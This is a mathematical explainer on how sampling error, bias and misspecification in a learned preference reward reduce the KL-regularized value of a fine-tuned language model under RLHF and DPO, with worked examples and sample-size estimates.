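# How errors in a learned reward affect the quality of a fine-tuned policy

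## The fine-tuning problem and what has to be estimated

In preference fine-tuning, developers adjust a language model so that its responses agree better with human judgements of quality. Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, so developers collect comparisons. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to estimate a numerical score, the reward, and then train the model to produce responses that score well. Because the comparisons are finite and people judge inconsistently, the estimated reward contains errors, which affect the trained model. How much they reduce the quality of its responses depends on how large the errors are, which responses they affect, and how strongly the training favours high scores.

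In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions for reward, a language model is a policy π that assigns a probability π(y|x) to each response y to a prompt x. Preference fine-tuning starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually a model already trained on written examples of good answers.

### From comparisons to a reward

Each entry in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two responses and a label recording which response the annotator preferred. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard setup, in which the reference policy writes both responses and a human expert chooses between them. Actual datasets do not always follow this setup. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues trained on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless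 dataset, which has 170,000 dialogues. The responses came from a language model they could not identify, so they had to make a substitute reference policy by fine-tuning another model on the preferred responses.

The usual link between labels and reward is a model that Bradley and Terry proposed in 1952. Under the Bradley–Terry model each response has a true reward r*(x,y), and the chance that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is

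P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r*(x,y₁) − r*(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the two rewards are equal, the annotator picks each response half the time. A difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of being picked, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%.

Maximum likelihood selects the reward function under which this formula makes the observed labels most probable. This is equivalent to minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. For a single pair of responses, if 73 of 100 annotators prefer y₁, the estimated difference in reward is log(73/27), or 0.99. Another hundred annotators might split 68 to 32 or 78 to 22, which would change the estimate to 0.75 or 1.27. Real datasets usually have many pairs with only one label each, so a neural network with parameters θ has to generalize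 across prompts.

The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards of the two responses. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt makes no label more or less likely, so no amount of data can determine the level of the reward for that prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is harmless, because two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal policy. An error in the reward therefore matters only where it changes the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. The labels do determine the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward would turn a 73% preference into an 88% one.

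### The objective and its solution

A policy that simply maximized the estimated reward would put all its probability on the top-scoring response. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a reward for safety, whose maximizer tends to avoid answering at all. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. It is the regularized value,

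J(π) = E[r*(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The expectation is over prompts and the policy's own responses. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. The notation can mislead, because Xiong and colleagues write this weight as η, while *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) writes it as 1/η.

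The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. For any reward r, define the policy

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Substitute this into the objective for one prompt, and the terms in π_ref cancel, leaving

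β log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π_r).

The term β log Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is π_r. The optimal policy π* is π_r for the true reward, and π̂ is π_r for the estimate r̂. Under the true reward, any policy π therefore falls short of the optimum by exactly β·KL(π‖π*). *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) uses the general form of this identity, which covers problems with many successive decisions.

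The formula also shows that the effect of a reward error depends on its size relative to β. An error of 0.1 in the reward difference between two responses multiplies their relative odds under the policy by e^(0.1/β). This factor is 2.7 at β = 0.1, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues, and 1.2 at β = 0.5, which they used for summarization.

### Two routes from labels to a policy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit r̂ by maximum likelihood and then optimize the policy against it, commonly with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO samples responses from the current policy, scores each by r̂(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and shifts probability towards those with higher scores.

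Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes the separate reward model. It starts from the expression for r in terms of π_r above. In a comparison of two responses to one prompt the term β log Z(x) cancels, which is fortunate, since nobody can compute that sum over all possible texts. What remains is a loss in the policy's own parameters:

−log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

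Developers minimize its average over the dataset as they would for any classifier. DPO still estimates a reward, but an implicit one, β log(π_θ/π_ref).

If the reward model and the policy could express exactly the same preferences, and every optimization ran to completion, RLHF and DPO would return the same policy, because both would maximize the same likelihood over the same set of possible answers. (This follows from the formulas above, not from a paper.) In practice the sets differ. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that are linear in d_R features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalization. Its error bounds depend on d_R for RLHF and on d_P for DPO. RLHF may therefore do better when the reward is simple to describe but the policy needs many more parameters.

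### Bias, sampling variance and mean squared error

For two given responses to a prompt, Δ* is the true difference in reward and Δ̂ is the difference estimated by a reward fitted to preference data. Δ̂ would vary if we repeatedly collected new data and refitted the reward, and the averages below are taken over those repetitions. The bias is the average of Δ̂ minus Δ*. The sampling variance is the average squared distance of Δ̂ from its own average. The mean squared error, which is the average of (Δ̂ − Δ*)², equals the squared bias plus the sampling variance.

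With one pair, 100 labels and a true difference of 1, a standard approximation gives a bias of about 0.01 and a standard deviation (the square root of the sampling variance) of about 0.23. The bias arises because log-odds are a curved function of the share of votes. For example, the average of the earlier estimates 0.75 and 1.27 is 1.01, slightly more than 0.99. Almost all of the mean squared error here is sampling variance.

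The same definitions apply to an estimated policy parameter θ̂, with a covariance matrix in place of a single variance. Ye and colleagues measure error relative to the limiting parameter θ̄, the value that θ̂ approaches with unlimited data. They show that the bias of θ̂ around θ̄ is at most of order d/n for d parameters and n comparisons, with a constant that depends on the curvature of the loss, while the standard deviation shrinks only as 1/√n. For large n, the bias is therefore negligible compared with the standard deviation. However, a network with billions of parameters and a hundred thousand comparisons has d far larger than n, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. An estimate can also have almost no bias around θ̄ while the reward that θ̄ implies misrepresents human preferences for many responses.

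"Variance" has further meanings in this literature. For a single reward estimate r̂ learned from one dataset, the across-response variance measures how unevenly the error r̂(x,y) − r*(x,y) is spread over the responses to a prompt, weighted by a policy's probabilities. If a prompt has two equally likely responses and r̂ is 0.3 too high on both, the variance is zero and the error does not change the policy. If r̂ is 0.3 too high on one and 0.3 too low on the other, the variance is 0.09 and the policy shifts. Liu's analysis contains both a covariance of the estimate over repeated samples and a variance of one realized error across actions. Reward spread is the variance of the learned reward itself over a policy's responses, which is not an error, since even a perfect reward has it.

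### Two definitions of the suboptimality gap

The suboptimality gap is the value of the best policy minus the value of the learned one, but papers define value differently. Liu and Xiong and colleagues use regularized value and compare with π*, as does *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026). Ye and colleagues use plain reward, the expected true reward with no KL term. Nika and colleagues define both gaps and track the difference between them.

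The choice can reverse a ranking. The figures below are an illustrative calculation, not a result from a paper. They assume one prompt with two responses, true rewards of 1 and 0, a reference policy that picks each response half the time, and β = 0.5.

| Policy | Chance of the better response | Gap in regularized value | Gap in plain reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy π* (reward estimated perfectly) | 88% | 0 | 0.12 |
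| Policy from an estimate that doubles the true difference | 98% | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Always the better response | 100% | 0.06 | 0 |

The perfect estimate ranks first in regularized value but last in plain reward. An estimate that exaggerates the reward by a factor of two does better in plain reward because the exaggeration offsets part of the penalty. Bounds on the two gaps are not directly comparable, since they measure distances from different policies on different scales. Nika and colleagues show that, for a policy π, the plain gap exceeds the regularized gap by at most β·KL(π_opt‖π_ref) − β·KL(π‖π_ref), where π_opt maximizes plain reward. More preference data will not eliminate this difference while β stays fixed.

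### Four sources of the gap

Sampling error is the part of the learned reward's error that comes from having a finite number n of comparisons. It is the only part that shrinks as annotators supply more labels of the same kind.

Collecting more data does not remove misspecification. Ye and colleagues distinguish two forms. Human choices may not follow the assumed function of the difference in rewards, or the true reward may be one that the chosen model cannot express. Nika and colleagues analyze the second form. If the best available linear reward is within ε_app of the true reward on every response, their bound on the RLHF gap gains a term of 2ε_app, which does not shrink as n grows.

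The optimizer may also fail to reach the policy that maximizes its objective. An experiment by Rafailov and colleagues comes close to isolating this problem. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, so they could give PPO the exact reward and remove estimation error. At equal KL divergence, PPO still achieved less reward than DPO, which learned only from comparisons. A bad reward estimate cannot explain this shortfall, but a single task with a small model gives little idea of how large the shortfall usually is.

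By design, the KL penalty makes even π* give up some plain reward to stay near the reference policy, 0.12 in the example above. In regularized value, this loss is zero by definition. Nika and colleagues bound the loss in plain reward by β·KL(π_opt‖π_ref), which can be very loose for text. If the best response is 50 tokens long and the reference policy gives each token a probability of about 37%, the divergence is 50, and at β = 0.1 the bound is 5. But they assume rewards between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 1.

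### What greater precision is worth

More data or a better estimator reduces only sampling error, so the narrower question is how much the policy improves when the reward estimate becomes twice as precise, meaning that its typical error halves. Sampling variance falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons or a method that achieves the same reduction with the existing data.

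In the bounds of Nika and colleagues, the sampling term for RLHF is of order √(d_R/n), so four times the data halves it. The term for DPO is of order d_P/(βn), so four times the data cuts it to a quarter. Liu also obtains the faster rate for a method that, like RLHF, estimates first and optimizes afterwards, because the loss in regularized value becomes quadratic in the error once the error is smaller than β. This suggests that how much a more precise reward improves the policy depends more on the measure of value and the size of the error relative to β than on the choice between RLHF and DPO.

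## How an error in the reward becomes a loss of value

A reward error costs value only by changing the probabilities that the policy gives to responses. For a single prompt the loss has an exact formula, and averaging it over prompts gives the loss of the whole policy. Let Δ(y) = r̂(y) − r*(y) be the error in the reward of response y, leaving the prompt x out of the notation. (In the definitions of bias and variance, Δ* and Δ̂ were differences between two responses. Δ without a mark is the error on one response.)

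### The loss as a divergence between two policies

Substituting the formula for π* into the objective showed that any policy falls short of the optimum in regularized value by β times its KL divergence from π*. For the learned policy this gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = β·KL(π̂‖π*).

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proves the identity in this form and bases its analysis of preference data on it. The derivation does not depend on how π̂ was obtained, so the identity also holds when an imperfect optimizer produces π̂.

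The divergence averages over the learned policy's responses, so its direction matters. If π* gives a certain answer 1% of the time and π̂ gives it 10% of the time, KL(π̂‖π*) is 0.144. If the two percentages are swapped, it is 0.071. In this example, overproducing an answer by a factor of ten gives about twice the divergence of underproducing it by the same factor.

A language model writes its response token by token, and the loss can be split by token too. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026), a paper on learning from demonstrations, proves the identity for a sequence of decisions. The loss equals the penalty weight β times the expected sum of the divergences between the learned policy's next choice and the optimal policy's, taken at each step the learned policy reaches. For a 200-token answer with an average divergence of 0.001 per token, the sum is 0.2, so at β = 0.1 the loss is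 0.02.

### From the divergence to the variance of the error

Since r̂ = r* + Δ, the learned policy is the optimal policy with its probabilities reweighted by the error: π̂(y) is proportional to π*(y)·exp(Δ(y)/β). To see how the loss builds up, introduce the error gradually. For t between 0 and 1, let

π_t(y) ∝ π*(y)·exp(tΔ(y)/β),

so that π₀ is π* and π₁ is π̂. The logarithm of the normalizing sum is A(t) = log Σ_y π*(y)·exp(tΔ(y)/β), and its derivatives have simple meanings. The first derivative A′(t) is the average error under π_t, divided by β. The second, A″(t), is Var_{π_t}(Δ)/β², where Var_{π_t}(Δ) is the across-response variance of the error under π_t.

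By definition log(π̂(y)/π*(y)) = Δ(y)/β − A(1). Averaging over the responses of π̂ gives KL(π̂‖π*) = A′(1) − A(1). Because A(0) = 0, integration by parts turns this into the integral of t·A″(t) from 0 to 1. Multiplying by β,

J(π*) − J(π̂) = (1/β) ∫₀¹ t·Var_{π_t}(Δ) dt.

This integral is exact for errors of any size. It follows from the steps above and does not come from a paper, though its ingredients are well known. *Statistical exponential families* (2009) gives the general rule behind A′(1) − A(1). For distributions related as the π_t are, the KL divergence equals the vertical distance between the curve A and one of its tangents, called a Bregman divergence. Here the tangent touches the curve at t = 1, and the distance is measured at t = 0.

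If the error is small compared with β, π_t hardly changes as t runs from 0 to 1, and the variance stays close to its starting value. The integral of t from 0 to 1 is ½, which leaves

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≈ Var_{π*}(Δ)/(2β).

*All in the Exponential Family* (2020), a paper on probabilistic inference, includes a graph of A′(t) against t that shows where the ½ comes from. The curve divides a rectangle of area KL(π̂‖π*) + KL(π*‖π̂) into two regions, and each divergence is the area of one region. For nearby distributions the curve is almost straight, so each region is nearly a triangle with half the rectangle's area.

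The approximation is reasonably accurate even when the error is not tiny. Liu proves that if the largest and smallest errors on a prompt differ by at most β, the exact loss is at most 3/(4β) times the variance of the error under the learned policy. The factor of ¾ is only 1.5 times the ½ that applies in the limit of small errors. For errors much larger than β, the loss grows more slowly than the square of the error.

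### Why small errors have a quadratic cost

The optimal policy maximizes the regularized value, so a small change to it does not reduce the value to first order, and the remaining loss grows with the square of the change. *PILAF* (2025), which proposes a way of sampling responses for annotators to compare, states that for a policy with parameters θ, the gradient of the regularized value is zero at the optimum, and the second derivatives are negative and scale as 1/β. According to *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, the policy's Fisher information matrix determines this curvature. It measures how quickly the response probabilities change as the parameters change.

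The argument also works with penalties other than KL. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) finds the same local quadratic form for other penalties in the f-divergence family, which includes KL. The curvature matrix changes with the penalty, so the loss of value from a given reward error changes too.

An analysis can miss the quadratic rate by discarding one term. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that answers a stream of prompts, receives a noisy numerical score for each answer and refits its reward estimate as it goes. The learned policy is the best one for its own reward estimate. Earlier work, including that of Xiong and colleagues, used this fact only to drop a negative term from the bound, which left a bound proportional to the uncertainty in the reward. Zhao and colleagues keep the term and obtain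 a bound that depends on the squared uncertainty.

The difference between the summed errors and the summed squared errors grows over many rounds. If the error in round t is 1/√t, the errors over 10,000 rounds sum to about 199 and their squares to about 9.8. After T rounds, the first sum grows like √T and the second like log T, which are the two rates that Zhao and colleagues compare. They also compute how the loss responds to a change in the reward at any point. Along the path from r* to r̂, where t now marks the position on the path, their derivative is (t/β)·Var_{π_t}(Δ), and integrating it over t gives the exact formula again.

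### Errors shared by all responses cost nothing

An error that is the same on every response to a prompt has zero variance, so it adds nothing to the loss of value in the formula. Bradley–Terry labels cannot reveal such an error, but it does not affect the policy either.

The variance also has a form that refers directly to comparisons. It equals half the average squared difference between the errors on two responses drawn independently from π*. The approximate loss is therefore

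(1/4β)·E[(Δ(y) − Δ(y′))²], with y and y′ both drawn from π*.

The loss thus depends on how well r̂ predicts the *difference* in reward between two responses sampled from the optimal policy. Annotators label pairs from another policy, usually the reference policy, so the average error on the labelled pairs can differ from the average error on pairs from the optimal policy.

Many published bounds use the average squared error, E[Δ²], instead of the variance, so they also count error that is the same for every response and causes no loss. For an estimate that is 0.3 too high everywhere, the bound of Zhao and colleagues includes a term of 0.09/β, or 0.18 at β = 0.5, although the true loss is zero. Their algorithm adds a bonus to uncertain rewards so that the estimate exceeds the true reward with high probability, and their proof relies on this overestimate. The bound gives the right rate, but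 it can be a poor guide to the size of the loss.

### Averaging over datasets

So far we have treated the error Δ as fixed. Across repeated datasets, the error on each response y varies around its average, the bias b(y). Let Σ be the sampling covariance matrix of the estimated rewards for the responses to one prompt. The optimal policy π* is the same for every dataset, so the weights in Var_{π*}(Δ) do not change.

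Written with matrices, Var_{π*}(Δ) is ΔᵀFΔ, where F = diag(π*) − π*π*ᵀ. The diagonal entries of F are π*(y)(1 − π*(y)), and the entry for two different responses is −π*(y)π*(y′). Averaging ΔᵀFΔ over datasets separates the bias from the scatter and gives

expected gap ≈ (1/2β)·[Var_{π*}(b) + tr(FΣ)].

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The formula is for one prompt and must be averaged over prompts. It comes from applying a textbook calculation to the approximation above.

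Var_{π*}(b) measures the effect of systematic error, which is the error that recurs every time the reward is fitted. Only variation in the bias across answers contributes to the loss. For example, if π* gives long answers half of the time and the fitted reward overrates each of them by 0.2 on average, the variance of the bias is 0.01. At β = 0.5, the expected loss is then about 0.01.

The term tr(FΣ) accounts for the loss due to sampling error in the estimated rewards. It equals the average sampling variance of the rewards, weighted by π*, minus the sampling variance of their π*-weighted average. The subtraction removes the variation that all responses share. For example, if π* gives two responses half the time each, and each reward estimate has a sampling variance of 0.04, then tr(FΣ) is 0.02 when the errors are independent and 0.002 when their correlation is 0.9. A reward model with very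 uncertain scores can therefore still produce a good policy if the errors mostly shift the scores for a prompt together. Methods that reduce the variance of the estimate affect only this term.

F also determines where precision in the reward matters most. For two responses, its weight is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that π* gives to the better one. This weight is 0.25 when π* is evenly split and about 0.02 when it gives one response a probability of 0.98, so the same small error causes about one-thirteenth as much loss in the second case.

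Developers sometimes add sampling variance on purpose to protect privacy. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studies training with differential privacy, a guarantee that no single record has much influence on the result. The usual method clips the gradient from each record at a threshold and then adds random noise. Clipping introduces bias, and the noise, which averages to zero, increases the variance.

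Cho and Sun apply the privacy protection only while fitting the reward. When the reward is linear in bounded features, each comparison has a bounded gradient, so developers can set the threshold high enough that gradients are rarely clipped. Cho and Sun prove an upper bound on the regularized gap that adds a privacy term to the ordinary statistical error. This is expected from the decomposition above, because independent noise adds a second covariance matrix to Σ, and the trace of a sum is the sum of the traces.

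### An example with two responses

In a hypothetical example, a prompt has two responses, the reference policy gives each of them half of the time, the better response has a true reward 0.5 higher than the other, and β = 0.5. The optimal policy gives the better response with probability σ(0.5/0.5), which is about 73%.

Estimating the difference as 0.7, an error of +0.2, raises this probability to 80% and lowers the regularized value by 0.0069. Estimating it as 0.3, an error of −0.2, lowers the probability to 65% and the regularized value by 0.0088. The approximation gives a loss of 0.73 × 0.27 × 0.2²/(2 × 0.5), or 0.0079, in both cases. The two exact losses differ because the variance of the error changes along the path from π* to π̂. Overestimating the difference makes the policy more lopsided, which reduces the variance, and underestimating it does the opposite. If the two errors are equally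 likely, the average loss is 0.0078, close to the approximation.

The losses are small in absolute terms but not relative to what fine-tuning can gain. Estimating both rewards as zero returns the reference policy, which falls short of the optimum by 0.060. (A bound in Liu, applied to a single decision, limits this shortfall to the squared range of the rewards divided by 8β, or 0.0625.) An error of 0.2 in the difference between the rewards therefore loses about an eighth of the available gain.

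An error of that size is also realistic for this pair, since it is close to the standard deviation that 100 labels would give. With 400 labels, the standard deviation would be about 0.1 and the expected loss about 0.002. For two responses, the expected loss is p(1 − p)/(2β) times the mean squared error of the reward difference, so squared bias and sampling variance have equal weight. A bias of 0.2 therefore causes about the same expected loss as sampling errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, although only the sampling errors shrink with more data.

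### The same errors in plain reward

Expected true reward without the KL penalty behaves differently, because π* does not maximize it. Along the path from π* to π̂, it changes at the rate Cov_{π_t}(r*, Δ)/β, where Δ is the error in the learned reward. This covariance is generally not zero at π*, so a small error changes the expected true reward in proportion to the error's size. The reward rises if r̂ exaggerates true differences, because the exaggeration offsets part of the KL penalty, and falls if r̂ understates them.

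The table below gives the exact changes for the example and for a second case, in which the reference policy gives the better response 10% of the time and the optimal policy gives it 23% of the time. All changes are relative to the optimal policy. The change in regularized value is the change in plain reward minus the change in the penalty.

| Reference gives the better response | Error in the difference | Learned policy gives it | Change in plain reward | Change in KL penalty | Change in regularized value |
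|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.2 | 80% | +0.036 | +0.042 | −0.0069 |
| 50% | −0.2 | 65% | −0.043 | −0.034 | −0.0088 |
| 10% | +0.2 | 31% | +0.039 | +0.047 | −0.0081 |
| 10% | −0.2 | 17% | −0.032 | −0.026 | −0.0061 |

In every row, plain reward changes four to six times as much as regularized value, because the change in the penalty offsets most of the change in reward. A fine-tuned model's average score reflects only the change in plain reward, which can be positive even when regularized value, the objective the policy was meant to optimize, has fallen.

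If the errors +0.2 and −0.2 are equally likely, the 50% case loses 0.0036 in plain reward on average. In the 10% case the average is a *gain* of 0.0038. The reason is the shape of the logistic curve, which relates the error to the probability of the better response. Below one half the curve bends upwards, so an error in the favourable direction adds more probability than an equal error in the other direction removes. To second order, for symmetric errors with variance s² and a true difference δ, the average change in plain reward is

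δ·s²·p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)/(2β²),

which is positive whenever p, the probability of the better response under π*, is less than one half. For language models that case is not exotic, since the best of many possible answers may have a low probability even under the optimal policy.

In the 10% case, the noise increases plain reward only because the penalty was stricter than someone interested in plain reward would want. The noise also increases the average divergence from the reference policy. Lowering β until the divergence rises by the same amount would increase plain reward by 0.010, nearly three times as much as the noise does, so the gain from noise doesn't show that noisy rewards are useful.

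Bias and sampling variance affect plain reward differently when it is averaged over datasets, but they have similar effects on regularized value. Chance errors that average to zero drop out of the first-order term and affect average plain reward only through their squares, while a bias stays in the first-order term. Two reward estimates with the same mean squared error can therefore lead to policies with nearly equal regularized values but quite different plain rewards.

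*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) draws a similar distinction for repeated choices among a fixed set of options. Even if a learner's regularized losses grow only logarithmically, it may not achieve the best possible rate in ordinary reward, because a strong penalty keeps its target close to the reference policy.

### A test of the formula in multi-step problems

Liu provides the most precise check of the averaged formula, using problems that involve a sequence of decisions with random consequences. A simulator supplies N random draws of what happens next for each combination of situation and action. The learner estimates the transition probabilities from these draws and computes the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were correct. The soft Q-function takes the place of the reward. It is the immediate reward of an action plus the discounted regularized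 value of everything that follows.

Liu's Theorem 3 states that for large N the expected gap in regularized value approaches

tr(WΣ_Q)/(2βN).

Σ_Q/N is the approximate sampling covariance of the estimated Q-function. W contains one copy of the matrix F for each situation, multiplied by the expected discounted number of visits to that situation under the optimal policy. With a single decision and a single prompt, the expression reduces to tr(FΣ)/(2β). It has no bias term because the bias in this setting shrinks like 1/N, so its square soon becomes negligible. The theorem also shows that no other estimator using the same N draws per combination can have a lower limiting risk in the worst case over problems close to the true one.

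Liu compared the constant with simulated losses on seven problems whose constants ranged over four orders of magnitude, drawing 3,000 datasets for each problem. With a million draws per combination, theory and simulation agreed to within 2.1% on all seven. The largest discrepancy was smaller than the simulation's standard error, so it is not evidence against the formula. With 10,000 draws, the simulated loss was up to 5.6% below the constant on problems where trajectories kept returning to the same uncertain situation, and within 1% of it on the others. Another simulation varied how strongly the optimal policy preferred one of two actions, and the loss followed the weight p(1 − p) as that preference grew.

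A developer training a single model will care about the spread as well as the average. In the limit, the gap is a weighted sum of squared normal variables, which has a long upper tail. In the two-response example, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 0.2, the average loss is about 0.008, but half of datasets would give a loss below 0.004 and about one in twenty would give a loss above 0.03.

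In Liu's problems the rewards are known exactly, and all the noise is in the transitions. The simulations therefore support the form of the conversion from an estimate's covariance to a loss of value, but they provide no evidence about human labels. *PILAF* derives a similar limit for human comparisons. The gap is again a quadratic form in normally distributed errors, whose covariance here comes from the comparisons. This gap is at most a multiple of a chi-square variable with d degrees of freedom, where d is the number of parameters. The chi-square variable has mean d, so the bound on the expected gap falls as 1/n with n comparisons. The derivation expands around parameters that reproduce the true reward exactly, so it leaves out any bias that remains with unlimited data.

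## How much a reward estimate varies from one dataset to another

The examples so far took the sampling variance of the estimated reward as given. If the reward is linear in known features and the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the comparisons determine this variance.

Let φ(x,y) be a list of d numbers describing response y to prompt x, and let the reward be r(x,y) = θᵀφ(x,y), a sum of those numbers weighted by θ. For a language model, φ(x,y) is usually the vector that the network computes just before its output layer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give d as 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. Estimating θ alone means training a new final layer while the rest of the network stays fixed. Developers usually train the whole network, so the linear case is a simplification.

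### The covariance of the fitted weights

For each comparison, let z = φ(x,y₁) − φ(x,y₂) be the difference in features, and let the label ℓ be 1 if the annotator prefers y₁ and 0 otherwise. With true weights θ*, the true difference in reward is θ*ᵀz, and ℓ is 1 with probability σ(θ*ᵀz). Maximum likelihood is then a logistic regression of the labels on the feature differences. At its solution θ̂, the derivative of the log-likelihood is zero:

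(1/n) Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − σ(θ̂ᵀzᵢ))·zᵢ = 0.

Each term is a prediction error, the label minus its predicted probability, multiplied by the feature difference. At the true weights, the prediction error averages zero, and its variance is σ(1 − σ), as for any yes-or-no outcome. This is also the slope σ′ of the logistic function. The covariance of one term is therefore

I = E[σ′(θ*ᵀz)·zzᵀ],

which is the Fisher information of one comparison.

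The same matrix governs how the equation responds to the weights. Moving θ away from θ* by a small δ changes the left-hand side by about −Iδ, because the predicted probabilities change at rate σ′. The estimate settles where this change cancels the noise, so θ̂ − θ* is approximately I⁻¹ times the average noise term. That average has covariance I/n, which gives

Cov(θ̂) ≈ I⁻¹·(I/n)·I⁻¹ = I⁻¹/n.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that for large n the error is normally distributed with this covariance. *PILAF* extends the result to smooth nonlinear rewards, replacing the features with the gradient of the reward, and to any rule for choosing pairs that leaves I invertible. For one pair labelled 100 times, with a true reward difference of 1, the formula gives a variance of 1/(100 × 0.197), or 0.051, and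 so the standard deviation of 0.23 used earlier.

### What a single comparison contributes

The factor σ′ depends on how predictable the answer is.

| True difference in reward | Chance that the better response wins | σ′ | Labels needed to match one label on a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 14 |

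The last column assumes the same feature difference throughout. When the better response nearly always wins, large reward differences of different sizes produce nearly the same labels. A hundred annotators would split about 95 to 5 at a reward difference of 3 and 98 to 2 at a reward difference of 4.

Because of the factor zzᵀ, a comparison provides information only along the direction in which the two responses differ. For example, comparing two summaries that differ only in length provides information only about the weight on length. At a given σ′, doubling the feature difference quadruples the information.

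The two factors often conflict, since responses with very different features tend to have different rewards. With a single feature of weight 1, the information is σ′(z)z². It is zero for identical responses, 0.20 when they differ by 1, and highest, at 0.44, when they differ by 2.4 and the better response wins 92% of the time. So the advice in *PILAF* to compare responses of similar quality holds only if their features differ a lot, which is possible when there are several features. For example, a long, accurate answer may tie with a short, slightly inaccurate one, and the comparison then shows how annotators trade length against accuracy. However, an exact tie carries no information about the overall scale of the weights, because every multiple of θ* also predicts a tie.

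Annotators differ in reliability too. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, model the chance of preferring y₁ as σ(b·θ*ᵀz), where b depends on the annotator and the type of question. If b is known, a comparison provides information b²σ′(b·θ*ᵀz)·zzᵀ. On near-ties, an annotator with b = ½ therefore provides a quarter as much information as one with b = 1.

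The number n must count independent comparisons. An annotator who ranks three responses adds three pairs to the dataset, but all three come from one judgement. The formulas of Zhu and colleagues imply that, under the usual extension of Bradley–Terry to rankings, a ranking of three equally good responses carries as much information as 2.3 independent comparisons. They also show that splitting rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, gives a larger limiting variance than fitting the ranking model directly.

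### From the covariance to the expected gap

For small errors, the gap in regularized value is about Var_{π*}(Δ)/(2β). Here the error on a response is (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀφ(x,y). Let Σ_{π*} be the covariance matrix of the features over the responses that π* gives to a prompt, averaged over prompts. The across-response variance of the error is then (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀΣ_{π*}(θ̂ − θ*), and averaging it over datasets gives

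expected gap ≈ tr(Σ_{π*}I⁻¹)/(2βn).

The matrix I describes what annotators labelled, and Σ_{π*} describes what the optimal policy writes. They are closely related when both responses in every labelled pair come independently from π*. The average of zzᵀ is then 2Σ_{π*}. If the reward differences are also small, σ′ is close to ¼, so I is about Σ_{π*}/2 and the trace is 2d. The expected gap becomes

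d/(βn).

With 10 features, β = 0.1 and 10,000 comparisons, it is 0.01.

Each feature adds 1/(βn), whether it varies a lot or a little. When a feature hardly differs between responses, its weight is difficult to estimate, but an error in that weight changes the policy less, and the two effects cancel. Since σ′ never exceeds ¼, d/(βn) is also the smallest value that the formula can give for pairs drawn from π*. If no two rewards for a prompt differ by more than 1, then σ′ is at least 0.197 and the formula gives at most 27% more. (These results are worked out here from the formulas, as are the numerical examples below.)

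The conversion holds only if the reward error is small compared with β. In the example, the variance of the error across responses averages 2d/n = 0.002, or a standard deviation of 0.045, which is a little under half of β. For a prompt with two equally likely responses and an error with this variance, the exact loss is 0.0091, so the approximation is about 10% too high.

With only 1,000 comparisons, the standard deviation would be 0.14, larger than β. The formula would give a loss of 0.1, but the exact loss in the same two-response case is 0.048. The discrepancy depends on how the errors are distributed over the responses. If they follow a normal distribution under π*, the formula is exact however large the errors are, because exponentially reweighting a normal distribution shifts its mean without changing its variance. As a rough guide, √(2d/n) should be well below β, so n should be well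 above 2d/β², which is 2,000 comparisons in the example.

The number of comparisons needed is much higher for the features of a real language model. With 4,096 features and β = 0.1, it is about 820,000, nearly five times as many as Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 dialogues provides. At β = 0.5 it falls to about 33,000, so a dataset of 170,000 comparisons would be large enough, and the expected gap would be about 0.05.

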